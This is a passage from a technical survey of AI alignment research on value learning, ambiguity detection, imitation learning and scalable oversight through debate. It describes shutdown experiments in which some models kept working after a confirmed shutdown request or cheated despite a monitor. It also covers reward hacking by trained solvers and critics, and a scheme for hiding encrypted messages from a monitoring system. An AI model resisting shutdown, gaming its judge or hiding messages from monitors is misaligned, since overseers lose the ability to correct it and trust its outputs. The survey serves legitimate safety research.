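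These are worst cases, and real people's rewards are unlikely to include a room that gives 910 and then takes away 1,000. An algorithm that considered only plausible rewards might avoid the problem. But the algorithm would have to exclude the misleading rewards without excluding the true one, which again requires knowledge that does not come from behaviour.

### Assistance games

In inverse reinforcement learning, the person just acts while the machine watches. In an *assistance game*, they are partners. At the start, a goal is drawn at random from a known distribution. Only the person knows the goal, but both receive the same reward. The machine therefore gains by watching and asking, and the person gains by acting in ways that reveal the goal. Alan Fern and colleagues introduced these games, and in 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a version for AI alignment. Their off-switch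 game is a small example.

Early assistance games had few possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses a building game similar to Minecraft with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The method combines planning with a learned model of how people act. In tests, the trained assistant reduced the number of actions people needed to finish a building.

This is real progress on the computational limits that had kept assistance games small. But the assistant still needs a model of human behaviour and a probability distribution over goals that includes the true one. Designers can list every possible goal in a building game in advance, but nobody can do that for everything people value. An assistant whose list omits the true goal will become confident in a wrong one.

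### Comparisons and written principles

Developers of language models mostly took a different route. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Leike, trained a simulated robot to do backflips by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which was better. About 900 comparisons were enough. A *reward model* learns to give each output x a score r(x), so that the probability of a person preferring A to B is

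P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, for example, people should prefer A about 88% of the time. Developers then train the main model to produce outputs that score well.

The formula is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β = 1, so the reward model still rests on an assumption about how people make mistakes. If confident errors reliably impress raters, the reward model will score them highly. Training hard to raise these scores can also lower the true quality.

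Anthropic's *constitutional AI*, introduced in 2022, replaces some of the human comparisons with a list of written principles. A model revises its own answers to follow the principles, and a model also judges which of two answers follows them better. The principles can be short because the model has already learned fairly well what words like "harmful" mean. Both this method and training on human comparisons use what a language model has learned from human writing. Neither extracts preferences from a model of a particular operator in the world, as the 2014 problem required.

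### The dispute over what language models have shown

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this success should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. His claim is about a function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is. Providing one takes more than understanding human values, since a system that understands them might lie or stay silent, but less than caring about them. He does not claim that MIRI's researchers thought AI would never understand human values.

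Barnett's evidence that MIRI expected it to be hard to learn what people value is fairly strong. Soares had written in a paper on value learning that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room when told to fill a cauldron, as a realistic picture of AI. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes to get their mother out of a burning building, and a genie could grant the wish by throwing her out. The difficulty is to capture all the judgments that an ordinary person would make. GPT-4 could already make many of them when asked, and it generally did what people meant instead of what they literally said. Barnett concludes that developers will soon be able to use such a model as an adequate "human value function", though getting a system to care about maximising it would remain a separate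 problem.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict human judgments. He said the hard part is getting values into a system's preferences, and that the complexity of those values matters because it makes the target harder to hit. Soares pointed to the abstract of his own paper, where he warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". He added that answering everyday ethical questions is much easier than naming something a superintelligence could safely optimise, which ordinary people cannot do directly either. Bensinger said that MIRI had never considered Barnett's function an important part of the problem.

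A commenter on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* compared Barnett's proposal to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good. That takes very little code, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Another commenter replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the decision-making system. This is a good reply to the analogy, but it assumes that the system will act on the language model's output.

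Barnett's case is stronger on timing. According to another commenter, Yudkowsky had expected AI to grasp human concepts only shortly before superintelligence or after it, too late to be useful. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to reach GPT-4's level of language so early. Developers have had years to use AI's grasp of human concepts in training and oversight.

The 2014 text partly supports both sides. Soares and Fallenstein separated knowing the operators' intentions from pursuing them, so the distinction made in the replies predates GPT-4. But they also listed extracting preferences as a separate technical problem, and Barnett is right that it has turned out easier than they suggested, at least up to the standard of an average person answering in text. Their own standard was higher, because the extracted preferences had to remain correct as the model of the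 operator improved. In the discussion of Barnett's post, David Krueger made the related point that the same AI might be safe as a chatbot but not as a robot, because a robot has many more ways to exploit small differences between its values and ours.

The shutdown experiments of 2025 and 2026 show that a model can understand an instruction and still not follow it. The models that Biyani and colleagues tested usually complied, but some carried on even after confirming that a request was genuine. Hudson's models usually tried to cheat despite the monitor. These results fit both Barnett's view that models now understand most instructions and MIRI's view that understanding an instruction does not guarantee obedience. The experiments do not test what would happen if a far more capable system optimised for a language model's judgments.

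How much this matters depends on what kind of system people build. Yudkowsky and Soares restated their pessimism in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* replies that a system can be safe without having long-term goals that people would be happy to see it optimise extremely hard. This is most plausible for systems of intermediate ability, which could help to make later ones safe. An approximate grasp of human values might be enough for these intermediate systems, but it would not be enough for the unrestrained optimiser described in the 2014 agenda.

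### Uncertainty about what is right

Even a perfect model of an operator cannot settle questions the operator is unsure about. Soares and Fallenstein mentioned Bostrom's suggestion that a system could work out what its operators would conclude with more information and more time to think. They considered this mostly a matter for philosophy and referred readers to MacAskill's 2014 thesis.

The approach MacAskill defended, which he developed with Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), treats moral uncertainty much like any other kind. Suppose somebody is 80% sure that eating meat is fine and gives it a value of 1 for the pleasure, but thinks there is a 20% chance that it is a serious wrong with a value of −20. Its expected value is

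0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−20) = −3.2,

so this person should avoid meat despite thinking that it is probably fine.

The calculation assumes that both moral theories measure value in the same units, but many theories provide no common unit. Some only rank actions, without measuring how much better one is than another. For these, MacAskill proposed a voting rule that gives each action points for its place in each ranking. A theory with very high stakes can also dominate the result, even if it is almost certainly false. For example, a theory with a probability of 0.1% and a million units at stake contributes 1,000 units.

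Other philosophers have proposed following the single most probable theory, or choosing the compromise that supporters of each theory would reach by bargaining. Following the most probable theory avoids comparing the theories' units of value, but it can mean ignoring a 49% chance of doing something terrible. Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson reject the question in its usual form, because they think what people ought to do depends on which moral claims are true, not on how sure anyone is of them. People can also be unsure which rule for handling moral uncertainty is correct, which leads to a regress.

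### Rulings

- *Operator Modeling* is reformulated as training models on human comparisons and written principles, which works well for everyday requests, but the new problem remains open because nobody has shown that the learned values would withstand strong optimisation.
- *Normative Uncertainty* is open, because philosophers have worked out several rules for acting under moral uncertainty but do not agree on which is right, or on whether there is one.

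## Noticing ambiguous cases and avoiding strange ones

A system that learns values from examples may go wrong on anything the examples leave open. Soares and Fallenstein imagine people correctly labelling many scenes of happy humans as good and many scenes of needless suffering as bad. Because no scene shows a happy-looking thing that isn't a person, the simplest rule that fits the labels might be that human-shaped things should look happy. A system that learned this rule might build large numbers of smiling animatronic figures.

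The 2014 problem *Ambiguity Identification* is to find the dimensions that the training data doesn't cover, so that the system can ask its operators about them. Soares and Fallenstein think the system's own intelligence could help it choose its questions. A system doesn't need deep knowledge of psychology to guess that people care whether the figures are human and don't much care whether there is a breeze. The 2016 version adds that the system should ask only when necessary. *Conservative Concepts*, which is only on the 2016 list, is the problem of getting a system that has to produce something to stay close to ordinary examples of it.

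### Answering only when every explanation agrees

Taylor and colleagues retell an old story about a neural network that the US Army built to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. It did suspiciously well, and researchers then noticed that all the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all the pictures of American tanks on a cloudy one. The network had only learned to measure brightness. Taylor and colleagues call the story a parable, but the computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them of a similar case in his laboratory, where a classifier identified bugs by the size of the bubbles in their microscope slides. A better tank classifier would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks under cloud, and would request a label for a picture of one.

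*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) made this idea precise. In *KWIK* learning, the learner starts with a class H of hypotheses, one of which is true. For each new case, it must either give an accurate answer or say that it doesn't know and then be told the answer. The probability of any wrong answer in the whole run must stay below a chosen limit, and the number of requests for help must also stay below a limit. An adversary chooses the cases, so the guarantee still holds when the learner's own behaviour affects what it sees next.

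If the class is finite and the answers are reliable, a simple method works. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the evidence so far, answers when they all agree, and otherwise asks. In an example from Li and colleagues, the owner of a bar wants to predict fights. One patron starts a fight on every visit unless one particular other patron is there to keep the peace. With three patrons, Ann, Bob and Cy, there are 3 × 2 = 6 hypotheses. Suppose Cy starts the fights and Bob is the peacemaker.

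| Who is in the bar | Hypotheses that predict a fight | What the learner does | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 of 6 | Asks, and learns there was no fight | 4 |
| Bob | 2 of 4 | Asks, and learns there was no fight | 2 |
| Cy | 2 of 2 | Predicts a fight | 2 |
| Ann and Cy | 1 of 2 | Asks, and learns there was a fight | 1 |

The learner makes three requests and no mistakes. It predicts the third evening correctly, although Cy was not in the bar on any earlier evening. Each request removes at least one hypothesis and never the true one, so the learner needs at most |H| − 1 requests, or five here. With 20 patrons the limit is 379, whereas a learner that memorised the result for each possible group might need more than a million requests.

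This meets the 2016 standard of zero significant mistakes. Taylor and colleagues cite KWIK as a precedent and name two obstacles to using it in highly capable systems.

### Rich classes and missing truths

One obstacle is that efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple classes of hypotheses. Suppose a control panel has 20 switches, and exactly one of its 1,048,576 settings causes an explosion. A learner that must never be wrong has to ask about almost every setting. If it were allowed one mistake, it would never have to ask, because it could call every setting safe until one caused an explosion.

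Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum prove in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that, for any finite hypothesis class H, allowing one mistake reduces the limit on requests from |H| − 1 to about √(2|H|). For a million hypotheses, the limit falls from 999,999 to about 1,414. The learner follows the majority when few hypotheses disagree and asks when many do, so after a mistake only a small minority is left to check. Allowing a mistake in order to make fewer requests is reasonable for a spam filter but would be a terrible choice for the control panel.

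The other obstacle is that the true hypothesis may not be in the class. If Bob gives up keeping the peace, the learner will still predict quiet evenings whenever he is there. It has only one hypothesis left, so no disagreement between hypotheses can trigger another request. In 2011 István Szita and Csaba Szepesvári extended KWIK to some of these cases. But even when all the hypotheses are linear formulas, the number of requests their method needs may grow exponentially with the number of variables.

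### Preparing for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, avoid small classes. Their agent's hypotheses can include every world whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, so it is fairly safe to assume that the true world is among them. The agent adds world-models to a set, most probable first, until together they hold more than a fraction β of its belief, such as 95%. Like an infra-Bayesian agent, it then follows the policy with the best worst case across those models. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, and is more likely to do so the more the mentor seems able to gain.

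Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the meltdown of a reactor. Cohen and Hutter prove that

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

Here w(μ) is the agent's initial probability for the true world μ. The constant c_E is the initial probability of a rival world divided by w(μ). The rival world is identical to μ until E happens, and all rewards after that are zero. If the rival starts out a hundredth as probable as μ, c_E is 0.01.

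1. Until E happens, both worlds predict the same observations, so the rival stays a hundredth as probable as μ.
2. The probability of μ is unlikely to fall far. For example, the chance that it ever drops to a hundredth of its initial value is at most 1%. If β is close enough to 1, the rival therefore almost certainly stays among the models the agent considers.
3. In the rival world, causing E earns nothing. The agent therefore chooses something with a better worst case or, if there is no such option, calls the mentor.

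If w(μ) is 0.001 and c_E is 0.01, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. The designers don't have to describe E or even be able to recognise it. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help tends to zero.

No other result comes as close to the 2016 standard for a rich class of hypotheses. However, nobody can run this agent with such a class, and Cohen and Hutter do not say how long it would take to need little help. The theorem also applies to good events, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing the first meltdown may also avoid producing the first cure for a disease.

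### Asking before an irreversible mistake

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the prior over worlds with a measure of similarity between situations. At each step the agent has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and its overall chance of survival is the product of these chances. The agent never observes these chances and learns only by asking what a mentor would do.

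They first prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help in an ever-smaller share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. This is because the possible situations may fall into so many unrelated regions that the agent never asks about most of them.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, and if advice carries over between similar cases. Let π(x) be the mentor's action in case x, and μ(x, a) the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there. The second condition, *local generalization*, is that

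|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for some constant L. For example, the right response to a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably nearly right for a 3.1 mm spot. The agent follows what it has learned in familiar cases. It asks if the action it has in mind is one that it has never seen the mentor take in a similar enough case.

Suppose it takes n numbers to describe a case and the agent acts for T steps. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), while the number of questions it asks grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Both the extra risk and the share of steps with a question tend to zero, but extremely slowly when n is large. With n = 10, halving the extra risk takes about two million times as many steps.

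Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where a single action can trap them permanently in a bad state. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and acts independently, so an agent that gets trapped early loses reward relative to the mentor at every later step. The total shortfall and the number of questions both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again more slowly than T.

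These agents make mistakes, but local generalization keeps the harm from each one small. Without such a condition, an agent might have to avoid every mistake, which the 2024 paper proves impossible in some settings where ordinary learning succeeds. The agent must also measure exactly how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call "a major open problem".

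A mentor may also be unavailable. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or act, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be negative without limit. If the agent always acts on the first case, however strange it is, its expected loss can be infinite. If every case is very strange, no strategy can guarantee good results, because the agent learns nothing by abstaining and can't safely experiment. But if the cases come independently from one fixed distribution, the agent's average shortfall tends to zero when it acts only within a trusted region around familiar cases and stops acting wherever the evidence shows harm.

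### What neural networks notice

Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced a modern counterpart of the tank story in 2022. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but designers can use this fix only if they already know what their training data lacks.

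In 2022, Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn proposed a method that looks for the neglected dimension by training several classifiers to agree on the labelled examples and disagree as much as possible on unlabelled ones. Given some unlabelled pictures of American tanks in sunshine, one classifier might follow brightness and another the shape of the tank, and a few more labels would show which is right. This brings KWIK's central idea to neural networks but without its guarantee, because a handful of classifiers can't represent every rule that fits the data, and the unlabelled pictures have to include cases that distinguish those rules.

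Other methods score how unfamiliar an input is, but they can fail badly. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that networks trained to model photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to pictures of animals and vehicles. Even a good detector might miss an American tank in sunshine, because American tanks and sunshine are both familiar separately from the training photographs.

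In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès fixed one of the weaknesses that Taylor and colleagues had pointed out in conformal prediction. They removed the assumption about the order of cases by adjusting the method after each error. The other objection from Taylor and colleagues still applies, because the guarantee covers only the long-run error rate.

Language models can answer "I don't know", but training doesn't always encourage it. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) discusses a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues that uses 20 datasets to test whether models abstain when they should. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at this on average, even in subjects the training had covered. Giving them more time to reason also made them worse, because they used it to invent the missing context. The average comes from only two pairs of models, so the exact figure may not hold more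 widely.

Asking a useful question is a separate skill. In QuestBench, a 2025 test by Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang, a model gets a problem with one fact missing and must choose the question that would supply that fact. Leading models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40–50% of the time on logic and planning problems. Later models may do better on both tests, but high scores would be evidence of good average behaviour and wouldn't show that a model makes almost no serious errors.

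### Ordinary screwdrivers

To illustrate the problem of conservative concepts, Taylor and colleagues imagine showing a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make screwdrivers. It might make extremely tiny ones, because they are cheap and the simplest concept that fits the examples includes them. The narrowest concept, by contrast, covers only the 10,000 originals. The system can't copy those perfectly, so it would conclude that it can't make any screwdrivers.

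One of their suggestions is to count as a screwdriver only what is unambiguously a screwdriver. A KWIK learner could do this by making only objects that are screwdrivers under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. But the result depends entirely on the class of hypotheses. If the class contains every possible concept, the remaining hypotheses overlap only on the examples, and the system is back to the narrowest concept.

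Much more research has gone into *adversarial examples*, inputs altered to fool a classifier. They are closely related to this problem, because a system that looks for the object with the highest "screwdriver" score is also searching for the classifier's mistakes. Training the classifier on altered images helps. In 2019 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues showed that searching for an image that a classifier trained this way scores highly can produce a recognisable object, whereas the same search with an ordinary classifier tends to produce meaningless patterns.

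This protection is incomplete even for small changes. On a standard set of small photographs, the best classifier of 2024 was right about 74% of the time when an attacker could change each colour value by about 3% of its range. People are right about 90% of the time. The usual definition of robustness also covers only small changes to an input, so it doesn't cover a tiny screwdriver, which differs a great deal from a normal one.

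Attackers can also use strange situations instead of small changes. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go player, in more than 97% of games by leading it into unusual positions. Their program lost to human amateurs. A follow-up in 2024 tested three defences, and newly trained attackers overcame all of them.

None of this work defines a conservative concept. Cohen and Hutter's agent may offer the best substitute, because it can avoid freak objects without a definition of a screwdriver. "A screwdriver shorter than any before" is a simple event to describe, so a prior that favours simple worlds gives it a fairly large c_E, and the theorem gives strong protection against it. The exact arrangement of atoms in one new, ordinary screwdriver takes far longer to describe, so the agent has little reason to avoid it. This is roughly the distinction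 Taylor and colleagues wanted, though an unusual but good screwdriver could also have a short description. A quantilizer would usually avoid freak screwdrivers too, if its trusted distribution rarely produced them.

### Rulings

- *Ambiguity Identification* is partly solved on both lists, because KWIK learners and pessimistic agents provably ask for help or hold back before serious errors, but only with simple classes of hypotheses or unlimited computing power, and always on the assumption that the truth is in the class.
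- *Conservative Concepts* is reformulated as adversarial robustness, which remains open because new attacks still defeat the known defences, and nobody has an accepted definition of the concept the agenda wanted.

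## Imitating people and overseeing systems that may mislead

A system that asks people about doubtful cases still acts on its own judgement in the rest. Taylor and colleagues consider going further and giving the system a single goal, to "do what a trusted human would have done" given time to think. *Robust Human Imitation*, on the 2016 list, is the problem of training systems to imitate people at complex and difficult tasks. Alternatively, the system could choose its own actions and a person could judge them. *Informed Oversight* is the problem of training such a system to take actions that its overseer can assess accurately.

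### A score for imitation

The main question about imitation is whether a system can be given a measurable objective on which it scores better exactly when it imitates better. Taylor and colleagues propose studying a version in which a system sees many questions that one person has answered, and must then answer new ones as that person would. They want a statistical guarantee that its answers eventually become reliably good. A carelessly designed objective could reward the system for operating on the person's brain to find out what they would have said.

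One of their suggestions was to train a second system to tell the imitator's answers from the person's, and to reward the imitator for fooling it. How well this works depends on how well the second system can tell the answers apart. If the second system can judge grammar but not content, the imitator will learn to write grammatical answers that may be wrong.

Taylor and colleagues also doubted that imitation would scale to hard tasks. To imitate an engineer designing a new kind of jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer. Building that model could be much harder than training a system to do the engineering directly.

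Language models have changed this picture. A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of mostly human writing. If p is the distribution of what people write next and q is the model's prediction, its average penalty is

E[−log q] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(p) does not depend on the model, and the second term is zero only when q equals p. Suppose a person answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time. A model that predicts 70% has an average penalty of 0.88 bits, and one that predicts 90% has an average penalty of 1.10 bits. For text like the training text, this penalty is the objective MIRI sought in its 2016 agenda, and nobody has to build a psychological model by hand.

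The doubt about hard tasks is more difficult to settle. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that models now rival the best people in domains where a program can check the answers. But developers reach this level with further training that rewards correct answers, so this success doesn't show what imitation alone can achieve.

Pretraining also lacks the guarantee. A model with a low average penalty can still, on rare occasions, give a terrible answer, and it learns from millions of writers instead of one trusted person. A model that acts can also drift into situations that nobody in its training data faced. Suppose an imitator errs once in 10,000 actions in the situations the person reaches. Over 1,000 actions in those situations, it would make 0.1 errors on average. But one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations and more mistakes,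 so the standard worst-case limit grows with the square of the number of actions, which gives 100 errors.

### Asking when models of the person disagree

Most theory about imitation assumes that the world restarts after each attempt, as if a driver received a new car after every crash. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop this assumption. Their learner starts with a list of hypotheses about how the person acts, and it works much like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent:

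1. It updates the probability of each hypothesis whenever it sees the person act.
2. It takes a hypothesis seriously if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the likelier ones.
3. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives.
4. If the hypotheses disagree, the lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the learner asks the person to act.

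For example, suppose one hypothesis gives "left" 60% and "right" 40%, and another gives both 50%. The learner goes left with probability 50%, goes right with probability 40%, and asks with probability 10%. As long as the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers plausible, the learner never chooses an action by itself more often than the person would.

If the true hypothesis starts with probability w, the chance that the learner ever stops considering it is at most α/w. The learner also asks for help less and less often. In a toy example, it started with 531,441 hypotheses and learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It averaged about 487 requests for help in 32,768 steps over 20 runs, and no client quit.

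The theorem that matters most for safety covers bad events. Let p be the probability that some event happens within t steps if the person does all the acting, and let s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of possible actions. Leaving aside the α/w chance above, the event's probability under the learner is at most

t²s / (27 · [log(y / log(1 + y))]³), where y = (t²s / 27p)^(1/3).

This limit tends to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, a w of 1% and an α of 0.01%, the limit for even a single step drops below 100% only if p is less than about 10^−73,000. The theorem therefore establishes that such a guarantee is possible, but the one it gives is too weak to use. The toy example suggests that the learner behaves far better than the proof guarantees.

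The theorem also requires that the true hypothesis be on the list, and that the world respond to an action the same way whether the learner or the person takes it. Cohen and colleagues admit that the first condition is unrealistic in many settings.

### A novel and some cat pictures

An imitator is useful only for tasks that a person could do with enough time. To go beyond those tasks, people can let a system choose its own actions and train it on their ratings, as developers do when they train models on human comparisons. The raters must be able to recognise a bad action, and Taylor and colleagues give two cases in which being more intelligent than the system isn't enough to do so.

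In one example, a system meant to write original novels copies an existing book and disguises it with a simple rewriting scheme. A text search finds nothing, although anyone who saw the two books side by side would notice the copying. In the other, system A draws pictures of cats, and system B must check that A isn't sending messages to system C. A encrypts a message with C's public key and hides it in the lowest-order bits of the image, which should look random anyway. Without C's private key, B cannot distinguish the message from noise, however intelligent B is.

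B could overwrite those bits, but only because somebody has already thought of this trick. Taylor and colleagues want a general strategy. They describe Christiano's proposal that the system output a report with each action. For a novel, the report might list the works it borrows from. Training would have to reward an informative report even when it lowers the action's score. Nobody knew how to do that, or what form of report could reveal an offence that nobody had foreseen. Eliciting latent knowledge is a later attempt to get the same kind of report.

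### Two systems that argue

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having an opponent write the report. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge, and each is rewarded for winning. An opponent that recognised the plagiarised novel could show the judge a page of the original next to a page of the copy, and the judge would only have to compare them.

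Their theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose one system claims that a calculation of a million steps gives the answer 7, and the other disagrees. The first states what the computer's memory contained halfway through. The second picks the half that it thinks contains an error, and they repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it. If the original claim is false, at least one half always contains an error, so a perfect opponent can narrow the dispute to a single wrong step.

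A judge limited to a modest (polynomial) amount of checking can, without help, verify answers to problems in the class NP, which have short proofs. Two perfect debaters would let the same judge settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical example. One system writes a long piece of software and another reviews it. The reviewer disputes the output of one function and then a single library call, until the judge only has to check which version of the library is in use.

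### Flaws that nobody can find

The 2018 argument assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Without it, debaters can face an *obfuscated argument*, in which both sides know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after it had turned up in experiments.

For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number is prime, when it is really the product of two enormous primes. The debater splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so it knows one of the claims is false. But to say which one, it would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

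One solution is for the debaters to write out their whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that the honest side can then win with little more effort than solving the problem would take. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the problem is, so a person could supervise the drafting of an entire contract by looking at a few sentences. They also prove a version for human judgements that vary at random and check its main theorem in Lean. But people must be able to check the complete argument at every point, whereas in the earlier form of debate the debaters need to write out only the disputed part. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols of the same kind with a single system instead of two.

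*Prover-estimator debate* keeps the short form. The opponent no longer has to find the mistake, only to say how likely each claim is:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each one a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The prover breaks that claim down in turn. The process repeats until the claims are simple enough for a person to judge.
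5. The prover gains, and the estimator loses, in proportion to how far the estimate turns out to be wrong in the direction the prover named.

Suppose exactly one of ten claims is false, but neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% probability. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is only 10 percentage points off. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little by obfuscating.

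However, an honest prover can also lose, because an estimator can cast a little doubt on many claims at once. The theorem therefore protects an honest prover only if its argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. For example, if an argument concludes that a drug works because two thirds of all studies find that it does, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. By contrast, if an argument has 1,000 steps and fails whenever any one of them does, ρ is 1,000.

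An honest prover also needs a strategy that can answer every smaller claim correctly. If both conditions hold, it can win against any estimator. Even if they don't, an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover from gaining much on average. The method therefore tends to fail by rejecting true claims, which is safer than accepting false ones. For instance, it would probably reject cat pictures that have no hidden message, because no system can prove that random-looking bits don't contain one.

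The guarantee is weak in other ways. If ρ is 4 and the depth is five rounds, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is only 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096, which would be a weak training signal. The limit on the estimator's effort grows more than eightfold with each extra claim per round. The result also concerns averages over many questions, whereas Taylor and colleagues had in mind systems that eventually make no significant mistakes. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

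### Judges weaker than the debaters

The theorems assume that the last, simple judgement is correct. Experiments test whether real judges benefit from real arguments. In early experiments, debate helped when only the debaters could read the text, but much of that benefit may have come from their quoting it. When the judge could see everything, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

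Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and visual puzzles whose answers a program could check. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with letting the proposer argue its case without a critic. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers.

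Debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the condition is plausible and developers can test for it in advance.

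In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people as well as AI judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and each judge chose between two statements before and after the debate.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
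| People, after hearing one side only | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People voting in groups, with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The improvement for people is real, but guessing would be right 50% of the time. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, so the result is better evidence that debate can correct misconceptions than that people can reliably supervise experts. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. More worryingly, in panels made up of copies of one model, judges in a minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, although diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

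### Training against a weaker judge

If a model trains on a judge's verdicts, it also learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge that set the rewards. In one version the judge was given only the solution. In the other it was also given a critique, from a critic whose reward rose as the judge's confidence in the solution fell.

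Without a critic, rewards kept rising while the solutions got worse, but adding one kept the judge accurate for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers who lack the true answers can't tell when to stop training. However, the debate version learned more slowly, since it used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch to train solutions. This may partly explain why its judge stayed accurate for longer.

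The critic also learned to cheat by writing longer and longer critiques. In early runs without a word limit, it won on almost every problem this way because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but could also keep an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to deceive the judge unless designers restrict them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

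In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues studied an approach that doesn't use debate, *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a strong model trains on labels from a weaker one. The strong model can outperform its teacher because the labels bring out abilities it already has. This is encouraging for people who will have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. But a strong enough student could learn to predict its teacher's mistakes, as the human simulator does in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

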